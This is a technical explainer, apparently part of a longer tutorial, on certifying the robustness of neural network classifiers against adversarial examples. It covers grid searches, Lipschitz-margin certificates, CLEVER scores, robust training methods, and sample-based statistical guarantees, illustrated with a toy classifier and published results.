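For images, the weaker requirement helps even less. In L2, the ball around each grid input of a digit image has a radius of 14τ, but neighbouring grid inputs are only τ away. A correctly classified grid input with a misclassified neighbour therefore has an adversarial example well inside its own ball, so it can't be an aggregator. This happens in L2 whenever an input has more than four numbers, and in L1 whenever it has more than two. It doesn't happen in L∞, where the cover radius is always τ/2. But the boundary must still stay at least τ/2 away from every correctly classified grid input, and a boundary that runs at an angle to the grid will usually pass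 closer to some of them.

The condition still works as a yes-or-no test of a region. Wicker and colleagues suggested reducing τ step by step until either the search finds an adversarial example on the grid or all the grid inputs are aggregators. The second outcome was impossible on a continuous domain with ℓ, but it is possible with margins. If the region contains no class change and no ties, its smallest margin is positive, so a small enough τ will satisfy the condition everywhere. If the region contains a patch of another class, a fine enough grid will have an input in that patch. The procedure can run for ever when the region only just touches the boundary, as it does for the toy classifier at d = 0.3. Otherwise it eventually gives the right answer, and repeating it for different values of d brackets the true safe radius to any desired precision.

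### The size of the grid

The procedure is too slow to use on images. With τ = 0.05, a pixel can take 21 values between 0 and 1, so the grid for a 784-pixel digit image contains 21^784 inputs, or about 4 × 10^1036. Even a neighbourhood with three values per pixel contains the 10^374 images counted earlier.

Such a grid may also be far too coarse. In the traffic-light network, the one-pixel change that turned red into green with 90% confidence altered at most three inputs. The confidence in green was at most 0.5 before the change, so it rose by at least 0.4 over an L1 distance of at most 3. Its Lipschitz constant in L1 must therefore be at least 0.13. The cover radius for this network's 37,632 inputs is 18,816τ. No margin can exceed 1, so the condition requires τ to be below about 0.0004, a tenth of one pixel level. Checking every 8-bit picture in the neighbourhood would take fewer runs than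 searching a grid that fine.

Wicker and colleagues ran a partial search, which they set up as a game between two cooperating players. One player picks a visually distinctive feature of the image, and the other picks pixels within it and decides whether to raise or lower them. They estimated that the game has roughly 1000^20 states for small images and 50,000^100 for images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They explored it with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out random sequences of moves and returns more often to the moves that have done well. This method is certain to find the best adversarial example on the grid only once it has explored the entire game. In practice, they stopped the search when its best result had not improved for a set number of rounds, such as 10 or 20.

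Their theorem applies only to a complete search, and these searches were incomplete. The experiments also did not use a fine grid, since each move set the chosen input numbers to 0 or 1. The program did find many adversarial examples. Given a minute per image, it changed the class of handwritten digits by altering 14.1 input numbers on average, compared with 8.5 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the network's gradients. Wicker and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found a safe network.

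### A lower bound from an unfinished search

A search that stops early can still give a lower bound on the distance to the nearest grid input of another class. Wu and colleagues get this bound with A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of the inputs it has reached but not yet explored from. For each one, it adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it next explores from the input with the smallest total. If the estimate is never too high, the smallest total is the lower bound.

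The ratio from the margin condition gives a suitable estimate. If z has class c, the lead of c can't disappear until the input has moved at least

g(z) / max over c′ ≠ c of (L_c + L_c′)

away from z, so no input of another class is closer to z than that.

For the toy classifier at x = 0.2 with τ = 0.05, the search starts with a margin of 0.537 and a total of 0 + 0.269. Its neighbours are 0.15, with a total of 0.352, and 0.25, with a total of 0.281. The lower bound rises to 0.281 and the search continues from 0.25. The next totals are 0.290 at 0.3, 0.296 at 0.35 and 0.299 at 0.4. They approach 0.3, the distance to the boundary, without exceeding it. The search can stop at any point and keep the bound it has reached.

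Adding the two distances is always safe in L1, because every grid input can be reached from x by steps that all lead away from x, and L1 distances add exactly along such a route. In L2, the sum can overestimate the distance. For example, one step right and one step up, each of length τ, end about 1.41τ from the start, not 2τ. A safe total in L2 is the square root of the sum of the two squared distances.

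These totals bound the grid radius, but the nearest adversarial example may lie off the grid. To bound the true safe radius, we have to subtract r, and the grid inputs have to be aggregators. The first total is an exception because it comes from the margin at x alone and applies to every input around x, on or off the grid.

### DeepGame and its extension to video

Wu and colleagues combined the two searches, using Monte Carlo tree search to lower an upper bound and A* to raise a lower bound. Wu's doctoral thesis
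 names the resulting tool DeepGame. The researchers ran it on networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. The traffic-sign network has 571,723 parameters and the ImageNet network has about 138 million.

For one handwritten digit, the upper bound on the safe radius in L2 came down to 2.84, roughly equivalent to turning eight black pixels white. The lower bound reached 0.012, or about three grey levels in a single pixel. The true safe radius could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 200. If 0.012 is a bound on the grid radius, subtracting the cover radius of 14τ gives a positive result only when τ is below 0.00086, less than a quarter of a grey level.

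Wu and colleagues give no numerical values for the Lipschitz constants, so readers can't check whether the margin condition held in these experiments. They state τ only for a comparison of attacks in L0, the count of changed input values. There τ was 1, so a single step takes a pixel from black to white.

| Tool | Digits: average L0 distance | Digits: seconds | Colour photographs: average L0 distance | Colour photographs: seconds |
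|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV (Huang and colleagues' verifier) | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV (Wicker and colleagues' tool) | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |

A lower distance is better here because it means the tool found an adversarial example with fewer changes. DeepGame did best on the digits. On the colour photographs, L0-TRE, a tool by several of the same researchers, found slightly smaller changes in a twentieth of the time. These distances are all upper bounds on the safe radius, so they show that DeepGame was a good attack for its time but are not evidence about its guarantees.

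Wu and Kwiatkowska extended the method to videos. They changed the optical flow, a field of arrows that records how each point appears to move from one frame to the next, rather than changing the pixels directly, and placed the grid over the flow values. They tested a network that recognises human actions in short clips from the UCF101 dataset. For one clip of a hammer throw, 20 rounds of a gradient-based attack gave an upper bound of 5,670.31 in L2 and made the network classify the clip as front crawl with 99.86% confidence. The lower bound reached 52.95 after 1,000 rounds of A*, about a hundredth of the upper bound. In a separate test that brightened whole frames, the lower bound was 548.68 after 10 rounds. Computing the attack's gradients took about 30 minutes per frame. Each round then took minutes, and updating the lower bound could take hours once the search tree had grown.

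Wu and Kwiatkowska describe changes within the lower bound as "absolutely safe", including those between grid points, but their theorem supports only a smaller safe radius. Their A* algorithm returns a lower bound on the grid radius, and the theorem subtracts half the grid width from it to bound the true safe radius. For a single flow field with one value per pixel of a 224-by-224 frame, half the grid width in L2 is 112τ. Subtracting this from the lower bound of 52.95 leaves a positive radius only if τ is below about 0.47, and they do not report which τ they used.

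To choose τ for the flow grid from the margin condition, we also need to know how distances in the flow relate to distances in the video. The condition limits how far the video may move between grid points, because the Lipschitz constants apply to the network's input, but the grid fixes only how far the flow moves. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that the relation between the two distances depends on how the flow is extracted, but they do not work it out.

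## Turning a confidence gap into a safe distance

A confidence gap is a difference in confidence, whereas a safe radius is a distance between inputs. Dividing by a Lipschitz constant converts one into the other. Suppose a network puts x in class c and x′ in another class. Between the two inputs, the confidence in c must differ by at least the pointwise gap ℓ(x), and the Lipschitz inequality allows it to differ by at most L times their distance. Their distance is therefore at least

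ℓ(x) / L

so every input closer to x than this is in class c. If we don't know ℓ(x), we can use its lower bound, N(x, c) − 1/2, which takes one run of the network.

For the toy classifier at x = 0.2, the gap is 0.269 and L is 1. The certified safe radius is 0.269, slightly less than the true safe radius of 0.3, because L is the steepest slope anywhere and the confidence in A only gets that steep at the boundary. Between 0.2 and 0.5, its average slope is 0.90.

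### The same decisions at different temperatures

Dividing both logits by a temperature T doesn't change any of the toy classifier's decisions, so the true safe radius at x = 0.2 stays 0.3. But the gap and the Lipschitz constant both change. The confidence in A becomes 1 / (1 + e^((4x − 2)/T)), and its steepest slope is 1/T.

| Temperature | Confidence in A at 0.2 | Gap | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
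| 0.1 | 0.99999 | 0.49999 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.030 | 0.1 | 0.2996 |

In this table, the certified radius shrinks as the gap grows. At T = 0.1, the confidence in A stays close to 1 until the input is near the boundary and then drops sharply, so L is far above the average slope. At T = 10, the confidence falls in almost a straight line and the certificate is nearly exact. Without its Lipschitz constant, a confidence gap therefore gives very little information about how far an input is from the boundary.

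Logit margins avoid this problem. At 0.2, the logit margin (the difference between the two logits) is 12 at the lowest temperature, 1.2 at T = 1 and 0.12 at the highest. The margin changes at a rate of 40, 4 and 0.4 respectively, so dividing the margin by its rate gives the exact distance, 0.3, at all three temperatures.

With two classes, the logit margin never gives a smaller radius than the confidence gap if we derive the confidence's Lipschitz constant from the logits, as most methods do. Let m be the logit margin at T = 1, and let M be a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the logits. The winner's confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)). Its slope in m is at most 1/(4T), so M/(4T) is a Lipschitz constant for the confidence, and the gap is at most m/(4T). Dividing the gap by this constant gives at most m/M, which is the radius the logits give directly. The confidence gap can give a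 larger radius only if we know the confidence's Lipschitz constant without deriving it from the logits, and the logits change fastest where one class is already far ahead, since softmax flattens those changes.

We can often recover the logit margin from the confidences alone, because the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax confidences is the difference between their logits divided by T. For the toy classifier at input 0.2, ln(0.769/0.231) is 1.2. This fails if the network rounds the confidences too much. At T = 0.1, they would be 1.000 and 0.000 to three decimals, and we could not recover the margin.

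### Certificates based on the margin

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives a certificate from the slope of the difference between two classes' scores. The score of class j, written f_j, can be a logit or a confidence.

1. Choose a radius R. For each rival j of the winning class c, find the steepest slope of f_c − f_j anywhere within R of x. Hein and Andriushchenko call this the local cross-Lipschitz constant.
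2. Divide c's lead over j at x by this constant. By the reasoning used earlier for grid inputs, j can't overtake c within that distance. The smallest such distance over all rivals, or R if that is smaller, is a certified safe radius.
3. Repeat with other values of R and keep the best result. A larger R allows a larger certificate, but it may also bring steeper slopes into the neighbourhood.

(The slope in step 1 is the size of the gradient. If we measure perturbations in L2, we measure the gradient in L2 as well. For perturbations in L∞ we use L1 for the gradient, and vice versa.)

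The grid condition of Wu and colleagues used the sum of two classes' Lipschitz constants, which can be much larger than the cross-Lipschitz constant. Suppose we add 100x to both of the toy classifier's logits. The softmax confidences stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the logits. The logits now have slopes of 98 and 102, so their Lipschitz constants sum to 200 and the certified radius at 0.2 is 1.2/200 = 0.006. The difference still has a slope of 4, which gives the correct radius of 0.3.

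Using a local constant also helps. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them, so a global constant would reflect only the transitions. The toy classifier at T = 0.1 is like this. Applying their method to its confidences raises the certified radius from 0.05 to about 0.23, which is the best R because the steep part of the curve lies mostly beyond that distance.

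They compared local and global certificates on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The global certificates were on average 0.69 times the size of the local ones for handwritten digits with ordinary training, and 0.13 times for small colour photographs with a training method called dropout. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used a global constant anyway, but treated all the logits together as one vector. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for this vector in L2, so that a perturbation of size ε moves it by at most L · ε. For the class to change, the winner's logit has to fall by some amount a and a rival's has to rise by some amount b, with a + b at least equal to the logit margin. The vector then moves by at least √(a² + b²). For a given amount of movement, a + b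 is largest when a and b are equal, and it is then √2 times the movement. The class therefore can't change as long as

logit margin ≥ √2 · L · ε

and the certified radius is the logit margin divided by √2 · L. When the toy input moves by 1, its two logits each move by 2, so L is 2√2 and √2 · L is 4. The certified radius at 0.2 is again 1.2/4 = 0.3.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, gives the certificate for a general Lp norm. By the same reasoning, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1 − 1/p), which is 1 for L1 and 2 for L∞.

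Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that uses the last layer's weights, where each class has its own weight vector. It multiplies a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers by the L2 distance between the winning class's weight vector and the rival's. This helps when the two vectors are similar, because a change in the earlier layers' output then moves both logits by nearly the same amount.

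### Finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant

The simplest way to find an L that is certain to be large enough is to bound how much each layer can stretch a distance, then multiply the bounds. If one layer can stretch a distance by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they can stretch it by at most 6. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, the bounds for the branches are added instead.

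In L2, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the most that its matrix can stretch any vector. Programs usually estimate this by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a random vector, gradually turning it towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early would make L too small and the certificate invalid. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive an error term that can be added to the estimate to guard against this. With one random start, their proof guarantees only about a 20% chance that the corrected value is high enough, but taking the largest value from 128 starts reduces the chance of failure to less than 10^−12.

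The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the true constant of the network. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect on a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The product gave certificates about 40 times smaller than their estimate of the true global constant would allow. Replacing the global constant with a local one enlarged the certificates by only another 13%. This suggests that some of the eightfold advantage Hein and Andriushchenko found came from calculating the local bound more carefully, although the two teams used different networks. The smallest adversarial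 perturbation found was still 1.8 times as large as the local certificate.

A certificate based on confidences also needs the Lipschitz constant of softmax, which is 1/(2T) at temperature T, or 1/2 at the usual T = 1. Many papers before Nair's used 1, which is safe but makes the certified radius half as large as it could be. Nair also mentions a paper that reported 1/4, which would double the radius obtained with 1/2 and could make the certificate false. No constant below 1/2 can be correct at T = 1. Nair gives an example with ten logits, two equal and the other eight lower by 20, where a small change in the logits moves the confidences 0.49999995 times as far.

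#### Semidefinite programs

The LipSDP method bounds all the layers together. It uses the fact that common activation functions, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0), have a slope between 0 and 1 everywhere. It combines this fact with all the weights into one condition on a large matrix, then finds the smallest L that satisfies it. Finding L this way is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably but slowly. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the bounds as tight, but notes that the matrix grows with the depth of the network.

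A newer method, ECLipsE, breaks the large problem into a series of smaller ones. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each smaller problem with a formula. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) presents a larger family of such formulas that includes ECLipsE-Fast as a special case and gives tighter bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the approach to local constants and offers three settings, called Acc, Fast and CF.

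| Method | Tightness | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | Often very loose | One short calculation per layer |
| LipSDP | Tight | Grows rapidly with network size |
| ECLipsE | Nearly as tight as LipSDP | Grows slightly faster than depth |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Looser than ECLipsE | Almost instant |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Acc | Similar to the more precise version of LipSDP, or better | Slightly longer than ECLipsE |
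| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Fast | Similar to the faster version of LipSDP | Shorter than Acc |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, CF | Tighter than ECLipsE-Fast | Almost instant |

The networks in the ECLipsE-Gen-Local experiments had only five inputs and two outputs, so these comparisons may not carry over to image classifiers.

#### Exact local constants for ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, the local constant can in principle be calculated exactly. Each ReLU unit is either on, with a slope of 1, or off, with a slope of 0. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function with a fixed slope. The local constant is the steepest slope among all the on-off patterns that occur in the neighbourhood.

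For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x. Adding the constants of the two terms gives 2, but the terms are never both on, so the slope is always −1 or 1 and the exact constant is 1. Exact calculation is difficult because each extra unit can double the number of on/off patterns, and twenty units can have up to 1,048,576. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that the calculation is feasible only for small networks.

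#### Attention layers

Some layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) excludes networks with standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, for this reason. An attention layer can still have a finite constant over a limited range of inputs, which is consistent with the statement by Wu and colleagues that every network with bounded inputs has a Lipschitz constant. To use that constant, we have to prove that the layer's inputs stay within the range.

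### CLEVER: estimating the constant by sampling

Estimating a Lipschitz constant is much easier than proving a bound on it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the same certificate as Hein and Andriushchenko but estimate the local cross-Lipschitz constant from a sample of gradients. They call the result the CLEVER score.

The method picks random inputs within a distance R of x and calculates the gradient of f_c − f_j at each one. It divides the inputs into batches and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the maximum of a quantity that has an upper limit, to these maxima and takes the fitted upper limit as L. The score is the lead of c over j divided by L, capped at R. Unlike LipSDP, the method is fast enough for networks that classify ImageNet photographs.

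Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that CLEVER can give too large a radius when a network's gradients are masked, using a staircase function as one example. Suppose the toy classifier first rounds its input to the nearest hundredth. Its output is then constant between jumps, so the gradient is 0 at practically every sampled input. The estimate of L is therefore 0, and the score equals R however large R is. With R = 0.5, the score at x = 0.2 would be 0.5, although class B still begins about 0.3 away.

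*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that the score is intended for a network's designers, who know what the network does to its input, so they can keep the rounding when they run the network but ignore it when they calculate gradients. It adds that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the tiny gradients of a softmax output close to 0 or 1, and that sampling many inputs makes some likely to fall outside any small region with masked gradients.

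They tested the reply on a 121-layer network and 100 ImageNet photographs, with 200 batches of 1,024 samples. For a change to the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142, while Carlini and Wagner's attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.206. The score fell to 0.102 when the network first reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and to 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation made the network look more robust.

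This is a good answer for transformations that the designers know about, but Goodfellow's general objection still stands. Suppose the gradient is very steep in a region that takes up one millionth of the neighbourhood. The chance that all 204,800 samples miss it is about 81%, and the fitted distribution would then not reflect it. The scores were below the attack distances, but this doesn't prove much, since the true safe radius could be smaller than both. CLEVER therefore can't certify that a network is safe within a given distance, though it may be useful for comparing networks.

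### Training for a larger certified radius

We can also make the certificates larger by changing how the network is trained. Tsuzuku and colleagues choose a target radius ε and, during training, add √2 · L · ε to every logit except that of the correct class. The training loss is then low only if the correct class's original logit exceeds the others by enough to certify that radius. Recalculating L at each step takes about as much computation as adding one more image to each training batch.

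On their small convolutional network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. That exceeds 0.97, the median distance at which an attack fooled the same network after ordinary training. Using the product of the layer constants now loosened the certificates by a factor of only 1.42, compared with about 40 before.

The method lowers accuracy. A larger network for reading house numbers fell from 98.31% with ordinary training to 96.38% with this method, although its accuracy against attacks of size 0.5 rose from 20.98% to 55.11%. If ε is too large, the network can do no better than give every input the same scores.

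#### Adding a reject class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, introduced GloRo networks, which have an extra output for rejecting an input. For each rival class j, the network adds ε · K to j's logit, where K is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the top class's logit and j's. The largest of these sums is the reject logit. The network therefore predicts an ordinary class only if that class's logit exceeds every rival's by more than ε · K, which certifies a safe radius of at least ε.

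For the toy classifier, K is 4. With ε = 0.1, the logits at x = 0.2 are 0.6 for A, −0.6 for B and −0.2 for the reject class, so the network returns A. At x = 0.45, they are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, so it rejects the input. It rejects every input between 0.4 and 0.6.

Two accepted inputs of different classes must be at least 2ε apart. If they were closer, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would have to belong to both classes. The accepted regions are therefore separate. For the toy classifier, they are 0–0.4 and 0.6–1, the same two regions that gave ℓ a value of about 0.20 earlier, but the network can now safely reject inputs between them. An attacker can still get the input 0.39 rejected by moving it to 0.41, but must move it by at least 0.21 to get it accepted as class B.

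With more than two classes, the reject class doesn't always make ℓ positive, because two unrelated accepted inputs can have matching confidences, like the pictures of a 3 and a 5 earlier. The guarantee comes from the margin and the Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't depend on ℓ.

GloRo networks need special training because an ordinary network would have such a large K that it would reject almost every input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) instead uses Lipschitz margins to detect adversarial inputs to already-trained classifiers.

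#### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Another approach is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its L2 length, so a layer that uses one has a constant of exactly 1. The product of these constants is 1 for any number of layers, and it is a tight bound for the linear layers. After training, certifying an image takes a single run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks.

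*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this approach to two billion parameters. It keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training, with a small correction at the end of each pass through the data. It also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image, with shifts. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all L2 distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign.

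The table gives their certified accuracy in L2. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 levels in one colour value, or about 0.65 levels in each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder sets of small photographs, with 100 and 200 classes.

| Data | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
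| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 plus AI-generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 plus AI-generated images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

These results show that Hein and Andriushchenko were too pessimistic about global constants in deep networks, at least when training keeps the constant small. But a larger network doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters improved accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding AI-generated images solved the problem.

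On ImageNet, their largest network has an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison reached 40.7% with the help of AI-generated images, which theirs did not use. They trained a separate network for a radius of 1, equivalent to changing one colour value from 0 to 255. Its certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network, but its ordinary accuracy is only 41.0%.

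## Estimating the gap from training and test data

The safety theorem of Wicker and colleagues requires a value for ℓ. They write that one can estimate it by examining the inputs in the training and test data, but they don't say how. One way, based on the definition, is to replace the domain D with the finite set of inputs we have.

### Sorting the scores

A set of 10,000 images contains about 50 million pairs. Sorting finds the closest pair without comparing them all.

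1. Run the network on every input and record the assigned class and all the confidences.
2. For each class c, make two lists of the scores N(x, c), one for the inputs that the network assigns to c and one for the inputs that it assigns elsewhere.
3. Merge the two lists in order of size, and find the smallest difference between neighbouring scores from different lists. (Checking neighbours is enough. If another score lay between the closest two, it would form an even closer pair with one of them.)
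4. Take the smallest result over all the classes.

Here is the method on six inputs to the toy classifier.

| x | Class | N(x, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.832 |
| 0.3 | A | 0.690 |
| 0.4 | A | 0.599 |
| 0.55 | B | 0.450 |
| 0.7 | B | 0.310 |
| 0.9 | B | 0.168 |

The closest scores from different lists are 0.599 and 0.450, so the estimate of ℓ is 0.149. Class B gives the same result because the two confidences add up to 1.

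With more than two classes, the lists can overlap. Suppose the inputs assigned to "cat" have cat scores of 0.40, 0.47 and 0.90, and the inputs assigned to other classes have cat scores of 0.10, 0.46 and 0.49. The estimate is 0.01, the difference between 0.47 and 0.46. Comparing only the lowest score on the first list with the highest on the second would give 0.09.

Wicker and colleagues mention only the second input, x′, in their sentence, so they may have meant to fix x and compare it with each example of another class. That estimates the pointwise gap ℓ(x). For x = 0.2, the six inputs give an estimate of 0.318, which is above the exact value of 0.269. The bound N(x, c) − 1/2 gives the exact value without any data.

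### Why the estimate is too high

The estimate is never below ℓ, because ℓ is the smallest gap among all pairs in the domain and the data contain only some of those pairs. Adding data can lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

If we draw m inputs to the toy classifier uniformly between 0 and 1, the nearest input on each side of the boundary is about 1/m away on average. The confidence in A has a slope of about 1 near the boundary, so the estimated gap is about 2/m, which is 0.02 for 100 inputs and 0.0002 for 10,000. The estimate falls towards the true value of 0 as m grows, so it mainly reflects how much data we have collected.

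Overestimating ℓ this way is unsafe. The theorem allows a grid spacing of up to 2ℓ/L, so the resulting grid could be too coarse.

Suppose all our data lie between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1. However many inputs we collect, the estimate can't fall below the gap between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.769 − 0.231, or about 0.537. With L = 1, the rule then permits a spacing of 1.07, which is wider than the whole domain. If we used this spacing to check every input within 0.5 of x = 0.2, we would run the network only at 0.2 and wrongly conclude that the neighbourhood is safe, even though the class changes at 0.5 and all inputs from there to 0.7 are in class B.

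Training data can be even more misleading. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains that networks tend to overfit their training data, which pushes their confidence in the correct class very close to 1. If every training image has a confidence of at least 0.99 in its assigned class, the estimate of ℓ is at least 0.98, wherever the class boundary lies. Test images are usually less clear-cut, and a single ambiguous one can lower the estimate sharply.

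The estimate is still a valid upper bound on ℓ. For example, the six inputs above show that the toy classifier's minimum gap is less than 0.2.

### What fresh data can support

A sample can't give a lower bound on a minimum over the whole domain, but it can give an upper bound on how often small values occur. This is easier for margins than for gaps because each margin involves only one input.

Suppose we draw m inputs independently from some distribution, after fixing the network, and the smallest of their margins is γ. Let p be a small fraction, and consider the inputs that make up the lowest p of the distribution when ranked by margin. The chance that one draw misses this group is 1 − p, so the chance that all m draws miss it is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives

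p = 1 − δ^(1/m)

With statistical confidence 1 − δ, at most this fraction of the distribution has a margin below γ. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.03%.

We can choose a higher threshold if we accept more exceptions. With 10,000 margins, at most about 0.16% of the distribution lies below the tenth smallest, again with 95% confidence. We have to decide which margin to use before looking at the values.

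The calculation assumes the m inputs are new to the network. Training data violate this assumption because the network's weights were chosen to give those inputs high scores. A test set also violates it if we use the set to choose between networks and then reuse it for the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only the distribution we sampled. In the example with two clusters, no input in either cluster has a margin below 0.537, so the guarantee holds as long as inputs come from those clusters. If the network later receives inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, 60% of them will have margins below 0.537. Park and colleagues, who derive guarantees for confidences from held-out data, state that their method can't handle such shifts or adversarial examples.

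### Holdout, scenario and conformal guarantees

Engineers face a similar problem when they use sampled runs to estimate which states a dynamical system can reach. They fit a set around the sampled states, then bound the probability that a new run ends outside it. Our threshold γ corresponds to the edge of that set, and an input with a margin below γ to a run that ends outside it.

The holdout method fits the set to one part of the data and counts violations in the rest. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) computes the largest violation rate compatible with that count. If M held-out samples contain no violations, the rate is at most ln(1/β)/M, where β is the allowed chance that the guarantee is false. For 10,000 samples and β = 0.05, the bound is again 0.03%.

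They compared the holdout method with wait-and-judge, a form of scenario optimisation. Scenario optimisation finds the smallest set that contains all the samples and derives the guarantee from the same data. Wait-and-judge does this by removing samples one at a time and re-solving the problem to see which ones affect the answer. Both methods used 3,000 samples and a β of one in a billion. For the holdout method, the table shows the best split they tried.

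| System | Method | Bound on the violation rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | Holdout, 1,500 to fit and 1,500 to test | 1.8% | 10–15 seconds |
| Duffing oscillator | Wait-and-judge | 3.5% | 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor | Holdout, 1,000 to fit and 2,000 to test | 1.9% | 35–50 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Wait-and-judge | 5.1% | 5.5 hours |

The split matters a great deal. With only 10 of the oscillator samples left for testing, the bound was 87.4%.

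For a single threshold such as γ, we don't need to split the data. Finding the largest γ that no sampled margin falls below is a scenario problem with one unknown. The standard scenario theorem then guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that a new margin falls below γ with probability at most 1 − δ^(1/m).

Conformal prediction fixes an error rate in advance and takes the threshold from a ranked list of scores. Its basic guarantee holds on average over possible samples. The chance that a new margin falls below the smallest of 10,000 sampled margins is about 0.01% on average, but it can be higher for a particular sample, so the bound with 95% confidence is three times as high.

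Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, prove that the conformal and scenario methods produce identical sets when their settings match. They also show that choosing the threshold after seeing the data loosens the conformal bound, because the guarantee must then hold for every possible number of violations and β has to be divided among them. With 1,500 samples, the average bound was 2.80%, compared with 2.26% for the holdout method. With 15,000 samples, the figures were 0.84% and 0.73%.

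They recommend the holdout method for a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation if the set must also be learned. Conformal prediction can need much more data. For a β of one in a billion, it needed 72,347 samples to keep coverage within half a percentage point of 95%.

### Extrapolating beyond the smallest value

These guarantees become very weak for events rarer than 1 in m. With m = 10,000 margins, we can claim with only about 10% confidence that at most 0.001% of the distribution lies below the smallest one.

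Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) address this problem in *Extreme Binary Classification* for uses such as cancer screening, where they want a miss rate well below 1 in N after seeing only N positive cases. They warn that the extreme values in a sample are too optimistic. For example, the largest of n uniform draws between 0 and θ averages nθ/(n + 1), so a threshold placed there will miss some later cases.

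They use extreme value theory, which shows that the tails of many common distributions have nearly the same shape once rescaled. They estimate how far the tail continues from roughly the √N largest values, then move the threshold out by that much. The same method works for the smallest margins if we reverse the signs. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) derives a Weibull distribution for the smallest distances between an example and examples of other classes, provided there are enough samples and a limiting distribution exists. The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues applies the theory to gradients instead.

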